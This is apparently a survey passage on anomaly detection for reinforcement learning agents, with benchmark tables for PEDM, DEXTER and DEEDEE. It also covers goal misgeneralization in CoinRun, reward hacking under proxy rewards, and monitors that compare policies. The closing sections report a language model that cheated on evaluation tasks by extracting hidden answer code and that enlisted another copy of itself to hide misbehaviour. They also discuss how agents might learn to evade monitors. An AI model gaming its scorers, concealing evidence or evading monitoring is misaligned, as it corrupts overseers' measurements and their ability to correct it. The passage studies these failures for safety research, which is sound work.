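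Haider and colleagues argue that sensor noise should not count as out-of-distribution in reinforcement learning, since the world still responds to actions as before. In their tests, they multiply the mass of a robot's body, apply a constant force to one part of it, or scale, shift or add noise to its actions before they take effect. Minor changes alter the original values by 1%, and severe ones by up to 100%. The table gives the average AUROC for severe changes. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to recorded combinations of state, action and next state.

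| Task | Gaussian on states | Nearest neighbours | RIQN | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Pusher (arm pushes an object) | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Reacher | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Cartpole is the clearest real case of a controller compensating for a fault so well that return barely drops: the policy lost only 2% of its return under severe changes. The Gaussian score did worse than chance there. Haider and colleagues attribute PEDM's success to its use of the action. Adding the action and next state to the nearest-neighbour score raised its AUROC on Cartpole from 0.49 to 0.65, but changed it by at most 0.02 on the other tasks, so a more accurate model of the physics probably explains much of PEDM's lead.

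PEDM did poorly on slow sensor drift, with AUROCs of 0.57 on CartPole and 0.63 on a walking robot. A one-step prediction starts from the previous reading, which already contains most of the accumulated error. The drift reduced these agents' returns by only 6% and 1%, so the missed alarms did little harm in these tests, but longer drift could do more.

A variant that used the spread of the predictions instead of their error reached only 0.49 on Cartpole under severe changes. Haider and colleagues suggest that the five networks often make the same wrong prediction with high confidence. Agreement among networks trained on similar data is therefore weak evidence that conditions are normal.

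Setting a threshold remained difficult. When the threshold was the highest score from five normal episodes, PEDM's F1 score was 0.92 on Cartpole but 0.60 on HalfCheetah, lower than what a detector would get on balanced data by always raising an alarm (0.667). HalfCheetah's episodes are five times as long, so their highest score was more extreme. Using the average normal score instead raised HalfCheetah's F1 score to 0.83 but lowered Cartpole's to 0.62.

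### Adding up small prediction errors

A change too small to detect in one step can become clear over many. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, tested whether a model's prediction errors still average zero. Over *T* steps with average error *D̄* and standard deviation σ, they compute

$$\tau=\frac{\bar D}{\sigma/\sqrt T}.$$

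A second network predicts σ, because some situations are harder to predict than others. In a driving simulator where the agent had to brake for an obstacle, the test reached an AUROC of 0.82 when the car accelerated 10% more strongly than in training. It reached 0.93 in heavy rain at sunset, which made the vision system overestimate the distance to the obstacle.

Gardille and Ahmad consider the test significant after more than 50 steps of 0.1 seconds each. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 70 metres in that time, so the alarm could come after a collision. Longer windows also magnify the effect of the model's errors on τ. If these errors average a tenth of a standard deviation instead of zero, τ reaches the usual 5% cut-off of 1.96 after about 380 steps, even without a fault.

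### Noise that becomes correlated

Most of these tests add independent noise or a constant change. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that real faults often persist, as when a smudge on a camera lens distorts many readings in the same way. They trained policies under independent noise and then, at a random step, made the noise correlated without changing its size. Each noise value depended either on the previous one (one-step correlation) or on the value two steps back (two-step correlation), which leaves neighbouring values uncorrelated. They added the noise to the agent's observations or to the simulation's true state.

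In the simplest test, the observation is only noise. PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 for one-step correlation and 0.50 for two-step correlation. The worked example leads us to expect this, because a model trained on independent noise can do no better than predict the mean, and its errors keep the same distribution after the change. The result also suggests that the size of the noise stayed constant. Nasvytis and colleagues illustrate the noise with a coefficient of 0.95, which would raise its variance about tenfold unless they shrank the fresh random term. Errors that much larger would have given PEDM an AUROC of around 0.8.

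PEDM did well in one case, Reacher with noisy observations and one-step correlation, where its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.87. With two-step correlation it was 0.50 to 0.51. A model that mostly predicts no change from the current reading would produce this pattern, because its error is the difference between neighbouring noise values. One-step correlation makes that difference much smaller, while two-step correlation leaves it unchanged. If this explanation is right, PEDM's errors shrank after the fault, and only an alarm on unusually low scores would detect the fault.

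Nasvytis and colleagues proposed DEXTER, which scores a window of the last ten states. For each number in the state, it computes 794 features of the ten readings, including their median, number of peaks, autocorrelations and frequency spectrum. These features overlap heavily because they all come from only ten readings. An isolation forest then splits the feature values at random until each window is separated from the others. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate, so they get higher scores. DEXTER averages the scores over all the numbers in the state.

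They also tested two statistical change detectors that assume Gaussian data streams. One, called OCD, looks for a shift in the mean, and the other, by Hock Peng Chan, looks for a change in a few of many parallel streams. The table averages results over tasks and noise levels. The last two columns give the average number of steps to an alarm when PEDM and DEXTER accumulate their scores with CUSUM. A missed fault counts as a full episode, usually about 200 steps.

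| Change | OCD | Chan | PEDM | DEXTER | PEDM, steps | DEXTER, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 140 | 39 |
| Correlated noise in the true state | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 128 | 81 |
| Altered physics, severe | not tested | not tested | 0.93 | 0.65 | 85 | 78 |
| Altered physics, minor | not tested | not tested | 0.65 | 0.74 | 171 | 48 |

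OCD can respond to correlated noise even when the mean stays the same. The average of ten independent values has a variance of 0.1, compared with 0.73 for the correlated noise in the worked example, so the average wanders as if the mean had shifted. Both change detectors did better than PEDM on Cartpole but were close to chance on Reacher, where they usually raised an alarm in the first few steps. The arm's readings change as it moves toward its target, so they are not a steady Gaussian stream even without a fault.

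The change detectors' thresholds also allowed many false alarms. Nasvytis and colleagues set them so that the average time to a false alarm equalled the average episode length. If the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, about 63% of normal episodes would contain one, even with perfectly Gaussian data.

### When smaller faults look easier to detect

When the physics was altered, DEXTER unexpectedly detected minor changes better than severe ones, with a higher AUROC and earlier alarms (after 48 steps instead of 78). Yet the minor changes were only about 1% and had almost no effect on the agents' returns. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that DEXTER needs a window of data, which may explain why PEDM beats it on severe changes. It does not explain why DEXTER does worse on severe changes than on minor ones.

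Haider and colleagues describe an effect that could push AUROC below the chance level of 0.5. In Cartpole and Pusher, the robot moves to a stable position and stays there. The recorded data contain few states from this start-up phase, so density-based scores are high at the beginning of every episode. The tests label steps before the fault as normal, which includes most of the start-up phase. If 40% of the normal steps belong to this phase and outscore every later step, a monitor that otherwise can't distinguish faulty steps from normal ones has an AUROC of 0.30. The Gaussian score's AUROC for minor changes was similarly low, at 0.27 on Cartpole and 0.23 on Pusher.

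Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. Under this rule, a Gaussian score with an AUROC of 0.27 would appear as 0.73, close to DEXTER's average of 0.75 for minor changes on Cartpole. A severe fault would raise the scores late in the episode and move the true AUROC from 0.27 toward 0.5, so the reported figure would fall. This would produce DEXTER's pattern, but confirming this explanation would require the unconverted AUROCs.

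The fast alarms may also include false ones. DEXTER's CUSUM version aims for false alarms in 1% of normal episodes. As printed, its algorithm sets the threshold from running totals that can drop below zero, but resets negative totals to zero during operation. This reset often raises the totals and never lowers them, so the false-alarm rate can exceed 1%. The results do not include the false-alarm rate on new episodes.

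More recently, Mittag and colleagues reported that the AUROC of a detector based on nonlinear dynamics fell from 0.90 in the usual comparison to 0.54 when they compared steps at the same point in an episode. They attribute the drop mainly to scores that drift within every episode.

### Two features instead of 794

*DEEDEE* replaces DEXTER's 794 features with two and keeps the isolation forests. The first feature is the mean of the last ten readings. The second measures how similar the latest reading *x*₁₀ is to the nine before it:

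$$k=1.5\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma^2}\right),\qquad d=\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2,$$

where σ controls how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The paper claims an average gain of about 5 percentage points in accuracy, measured by AUROC, at roughly one six-hundredth of the compute.

Its tables do contain a gain of that size. Over twelve tests with correlated noise in the observations, DEEDEE's average AUROC was 0.855, compared with 0.806 for DEXTER. The gain was 8 points on Reacher and 2 on Cartpole. With correlated noise in the true state, the average gain was 9 points. The paper also states that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all twelve observation tests, but PEDM scored higher in one, 0.87 to 0.82.

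The compute figure is weaker. It matches the difference in training time. DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train, while DEXTER took 20 minutes, about 550 times as long, and PEDM took 4 minutes, 110 times as long. Training happens once, but a monitor on a small robot has to compute a score at every step, and the paper doesn't report how long scoring takes. DEEDEE also needed 100 extra episodes to tune σ, more than twice the 45 used for training.

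*DEEDEE* leaves open why the method detects correlated noise when neither feature measures correlation explicitly. The worked example suggests an answer. If ρ_j is the correlation between readings *j* steps apart and each reading has variance 1, the expected value of *d* is

$$\mathbb E[d]=2\sum_{j=1}^{9}(1-\rho_j).$$

For independent noise this is 18. It falls to 7.0 with the one-step coefficient of 0.9, and to 11.8 with the same coefficient for two-step noise. The similarity feature is therefore another measure of autocorrelation. The mean also responds to autocorrelation, because averages of correlated noise vary more. A version with only the similarity feature had an average AUROC of 0.816 on noisy observations, so it did about as well with one number per window as DEXTER did with 794.

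The noise tests are therefore easy for a monitor that measures the right quantity, and they change little else. Altered physics is a harder test of whether simple statistics are enough. Across twenty such settings, DEEDEE averaged an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.79 for DEXTER. For severe changes in Reacher, DEEDEE averaged 0.68, while PEDM reached 0.89.

DEEDEE's AUROC also barely depended on the size of the fault, and was exactly the same for minor and severe changes in seven of ten comparisons. A monitor that detects altered physics should do better when the alteration is larger, so the start-up phase or some other regular feature of the episodes may account for much of DEEDEE's performance.

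*DEEDEE* calls for harder benchmarks. One candidate is a fault that changes only the relation between two readings, because DEXTER and DEEDEE both score each reading separately and average the results. If one of two neighbouring thermometers began to report the temperature of a different but similar room, each record could look normal on its own, and neither detector would flag the fault. The plain Mahalanobis distance, which includes the covariance between the two readings, could detect it from a single pair of readings.

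## Failures on familiar states or with high recorded reward

The monitors described so far can detect a fault only if it changes the states, the transitions between them or the recorded rewards. A capable agent with the wrong goal may leave some of these unchanged. It can fail on screens that look like its training data, or collect high recorded reward while the outcome its designers wanted gets worse.

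### An agent that runs past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the far right next to a wall. When they moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach.

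In the training levels, moving right and reaching the coin earned the same reward, so training could not separate the two goals. To find out what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the end wall. The agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

In the company paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that this agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. But a simple program that only walked and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

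More varied training largely prevents the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing coins randomly in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. However, it is hard for developers to know in advance which feature to vary.

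### Which scores could detect the moved coin

If the coin has no effect on the agent's feature vector, a Gaussian score on features is the same for a screen from the middle of a level with or without a coin. The screen without a coin is an ordinary training screen, so the AUROC for distinguishing the two is 0.5 however well the Gaussian fits. Langosco and colleagues found some evidence that the coin has little effect. Using 950 images, they compared the agent's estimates of future reward with and without a coin in view and found no discernible difference. The coin could still affect the features without changing these estimates.

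A model that predicts the next state would probably do no better, because the game's physics and controls have not changed. Scores computed over a window of states might detect the failure, but only after the agent has passed the coin and got stuck at the end wall. In training, a level ended when the agent reached the coin beside that wall, but now the agent can stand there for hundreds of steps.

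Recorded reward would reveal the failure within a few levels if the operator records whether the agent touched the coin. Suppose the agent misses the coin in 2% of normal levels, and in 41% once the coin moves, as in the test by Armstrong and colleagues. A monitor that raises an alarm after two or more misses in ten levels would then detect the change 96% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.6% per ten levels. A log that instead counts reaching the end of the level as success would have been accurate throughout training, but once the coin moves it would still record success in almost every level.

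### Testing anomaly scores on the moved coin

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested several scores on this kind of agent. Whenever a score crossed its threshold, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins chose the next action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin when it had help on the same share of steps.

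Five scores measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. With these scores, the agent asked for help mostly at the far right wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when the coin came into view. Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal inputs close to a single centre and uses the distance from that centre as the anomaly score. It did somewhat better, especially when applied to the agent's features, but its alarms showed no connection with the coin either. Asking for help at random beat the five uncertainty scores and did about as well as Deep SVDD.

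This comparison measures how useful the help was, which is not quite the same as detection. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some bring help before the agent has passed the coin. A score could detect the coin perfectly and still bring little benefit if help came too late.

Trinh and colleagues also tested more directly whether the agent's features represent the coin. They trained two controllers to decide when to ask for help, using levels with moved coins. An operator could not normally train on such levels. The controller that received the raw screen asked for help on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never when it was absent. The controller that received only the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, typically near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the features do not represent the coin. They did not test a Gaussian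 score, but one fitted to the same features would have the same limitation.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 19 tasks. No method was best on more than three, and random requests again did surprisingly well. On 15 of the 19 tasks, controllers trained on the test conditions did better when their input included raw observations than when they had only the agent's features or action probabilities. This supports the general point about features but does not repeat the moved-coin test, because the CoinRun levels in this comparison vary in difficulty rather than coin position.

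Armstrong and colleagues used unlabelled screens from 50 new levels to find two reward functions that both fit the training data. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other getting the coin. After a person chose the coin reward, further training raised the success rate from 59.13% to 71.70%. A monitor could likewise raise an alarm when two such reward functions begin to give different values. The evidence so far comes from one game and a proprietary algorithm.

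Most recent work addresses goal misgeneralization before deployment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the failure less likely by changing how training levels are chosen. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how developers trained it, using more than 100 training procedures. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, so a person can read the rules and notice that they ignore the goal's position.

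### When the recorded reward is wrong

In CoinRun, the reward is correct and the failing agent earns less of it. When the reward only approximates what designers want, an agent can fail while earning more of it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this approximation the proxy reward and the intended measure the true reward. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward at the expense of the true reward.

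They built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained policies whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Five of the nine proxies led to worse true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly once the policy reached a certain size.

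One of these drops occurred on a motorway with a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small policies merged the cars they controlled into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger policies stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. In an invented example, 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the others travel at 25 and the average speed rises to 23.8. Over one kilometre, every journey takes 50 seconds if the car merges. If it stops and takes ten minutes, the average journey rises to 67 seconds, even though the other 20 cars arrive sooner.

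A reward test on average speed would count the larger policy as an improvement. More fundamentally, the operator would normally record the reference data from the policy about to be deployed. If that policy already stops its cars, the reference data include stopped cars as normal behavior. That behavior doesn't change after deployment, so a Gaussian score on states would also stay low.

Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated, as they were in most of the cases Pan and colleagues found. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain this in *Correlated Proxies* by defining the correlation over the states and actions of a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Optimising the proxy can take an agent to states that the base policy rarely visits, where the correlation no longer holds. To discourage this during training, they penalised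 differences from the base policy in the states and actions visited, which gave better true reward than penalising differences in action probabilities alone. This suggests that a Gaussian score might detect some reward hacking if its reference data came from a trusted policy, but it would also flag harmless novelty, such as a better way to do the task.

### Comparing a suspect policy with a trusted one

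Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task that does not require the true reward. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. It lets the suspect policy act and, at regular intervals, compares its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same state. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance. For a list of possible actions, their version is

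$$H(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a\left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2,$$

where *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they agree completely and 1 when they share no possible action. In the epidemic task, the actions are to tighten, keep or relax the rules. If the suspect policy gives these probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the trusted policy gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the distance is 0.32.

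This detector measures whether the agent's action is unusual for its state, whereas a state score measures only whether the state is unusual. For example, a car at the end of a slip road is in a familiar state, but the distance rises if the suspect policy brakes where the trusted policy would accelerate. The detector therefore needs a trusted policy as well as recorded data, and that policy has to give sensible actions even in states it might never have reached by itself.

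The table gives the AUROC of three detectors. One averages the Hellinger distance over the run, and another averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a similar measure. The third uses the range, which is the largest Hellinger distance in the run minus the smallest.

| Task and error in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
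| Merging, goals weighted wrongly | 7 of 10 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed in place of journey time | 7 of 23 | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck, goals weighted wrongly | 9 of 12 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

No detector works well on every task. In the epidemic task, the larger policy tightened the rules earlier than the smaller one, so the two may have differed greatly for only a short time. If the distance between them is 0.8 on ten of 200 days and zero on the rest, the mean is only 0.04 but the range is 0.8. This could explain why the range did much better than the mean on this task.

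The samples are also small. With seven problematic and three acceptable policies, there are only 21 pairs to compare, and an AUROC of 0.810 means the detector ranked 17 of them correctly. Pan and colleagues report the best F1 score over all thresholds. In five of the 15 results, including all three for the first task in the table, a detector that called every policy problematic would get the same score. The results show that action differences carry some information about reward hacking, but they do not establish a usable detector.

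### Cheating that the scorer counts as success

A recent evaluation of a language model shows how much a recorded score can depend on whether it includes cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

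| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Still, a monitor that took its rewards from the tasks' own scorers would score successful cheating as good performance. METR did not test any of the Gaussian or reward-based monitors described here.

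Researchers have begun to build detectors for this kind of behaviour, often by having another language model read the record of what the agent did. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six models on about 5,000 responses from six data sets. The best reached an AUROC of 0.962. However, the four strongest models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two data sets in which agents used tools over many steps, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Those two data sets are the closest to how such agents work in deployment, but they also differ from the others in length and type of task, so the use of tools may not be the cause.

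This kind of reader can compare the agent's actions with a description of the task, which Gaussian scores and reward tests don't use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) instead monitors the model's internal activations. The method needs examples of reward hacking to find the direction that separates their average activations from those for other behaviour. It then adjusts the activations when they go too far in that direction.

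Anomaly scores may be more useful during training, when the onset of reward hacking produces a change to detect. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) applies an isolation forest to ten statistics of the rewards, including their trend and sudden jumps, so an implausible rise can trigger an alarm as well as a fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which policies trained too hard against a learned reward model moved outside the compact region that normal data occupied in that model's internal features. A Gaussian score could measure this departure. But if developers also train the agent to keep the score low, it may learn to cheat without triggering the alarm, and Pan and colleagues warn that such detectors would have to work despite such training.

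### What a silent monitor tells an operator

These failures don't make the scores less useful for detecting change, which is what their designers built them to do. In the lunar-lander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues report AUROCs for the best detector of at least 0.998 on added sensor noise, missing readings and broken correlations between readings, and 0.919 on a stuck engine. For a change in the effect of the agent's actions, the best AUROC was only 0.636, so even for changes in the physics, the absence of an alarm can be weak evidence that nothing has changed.

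A monitor's silence is evidence against a fault only to the extent that the fault makes an alarm more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a deployed agent has a sensor fault, a 10% chance that it has a wrong goal that leaves the anomaly score unchanged, and an 80% chance that it has neither. The monitor raises an alarm in 95% of runs with the sensor fault and in 5% of all other runs. After one silent run, the chance of a sensor fault falls from 10% to 0.6%. The chance of a wrong goal rises slightly, from 10% to 11%, because the sensor fault is now less likely, and it would still be 11% after a thousand more silent runs.

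An absence of alerts could be even weaker evidence of good behaviour if a system can learn to avoid detection. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also reveal more serious problems. METR could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer visible problems, since those models might have learned to hide them. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says that ordinary pre-release testing cannot establish whether a model has improved or has only become better at evading the monitors.
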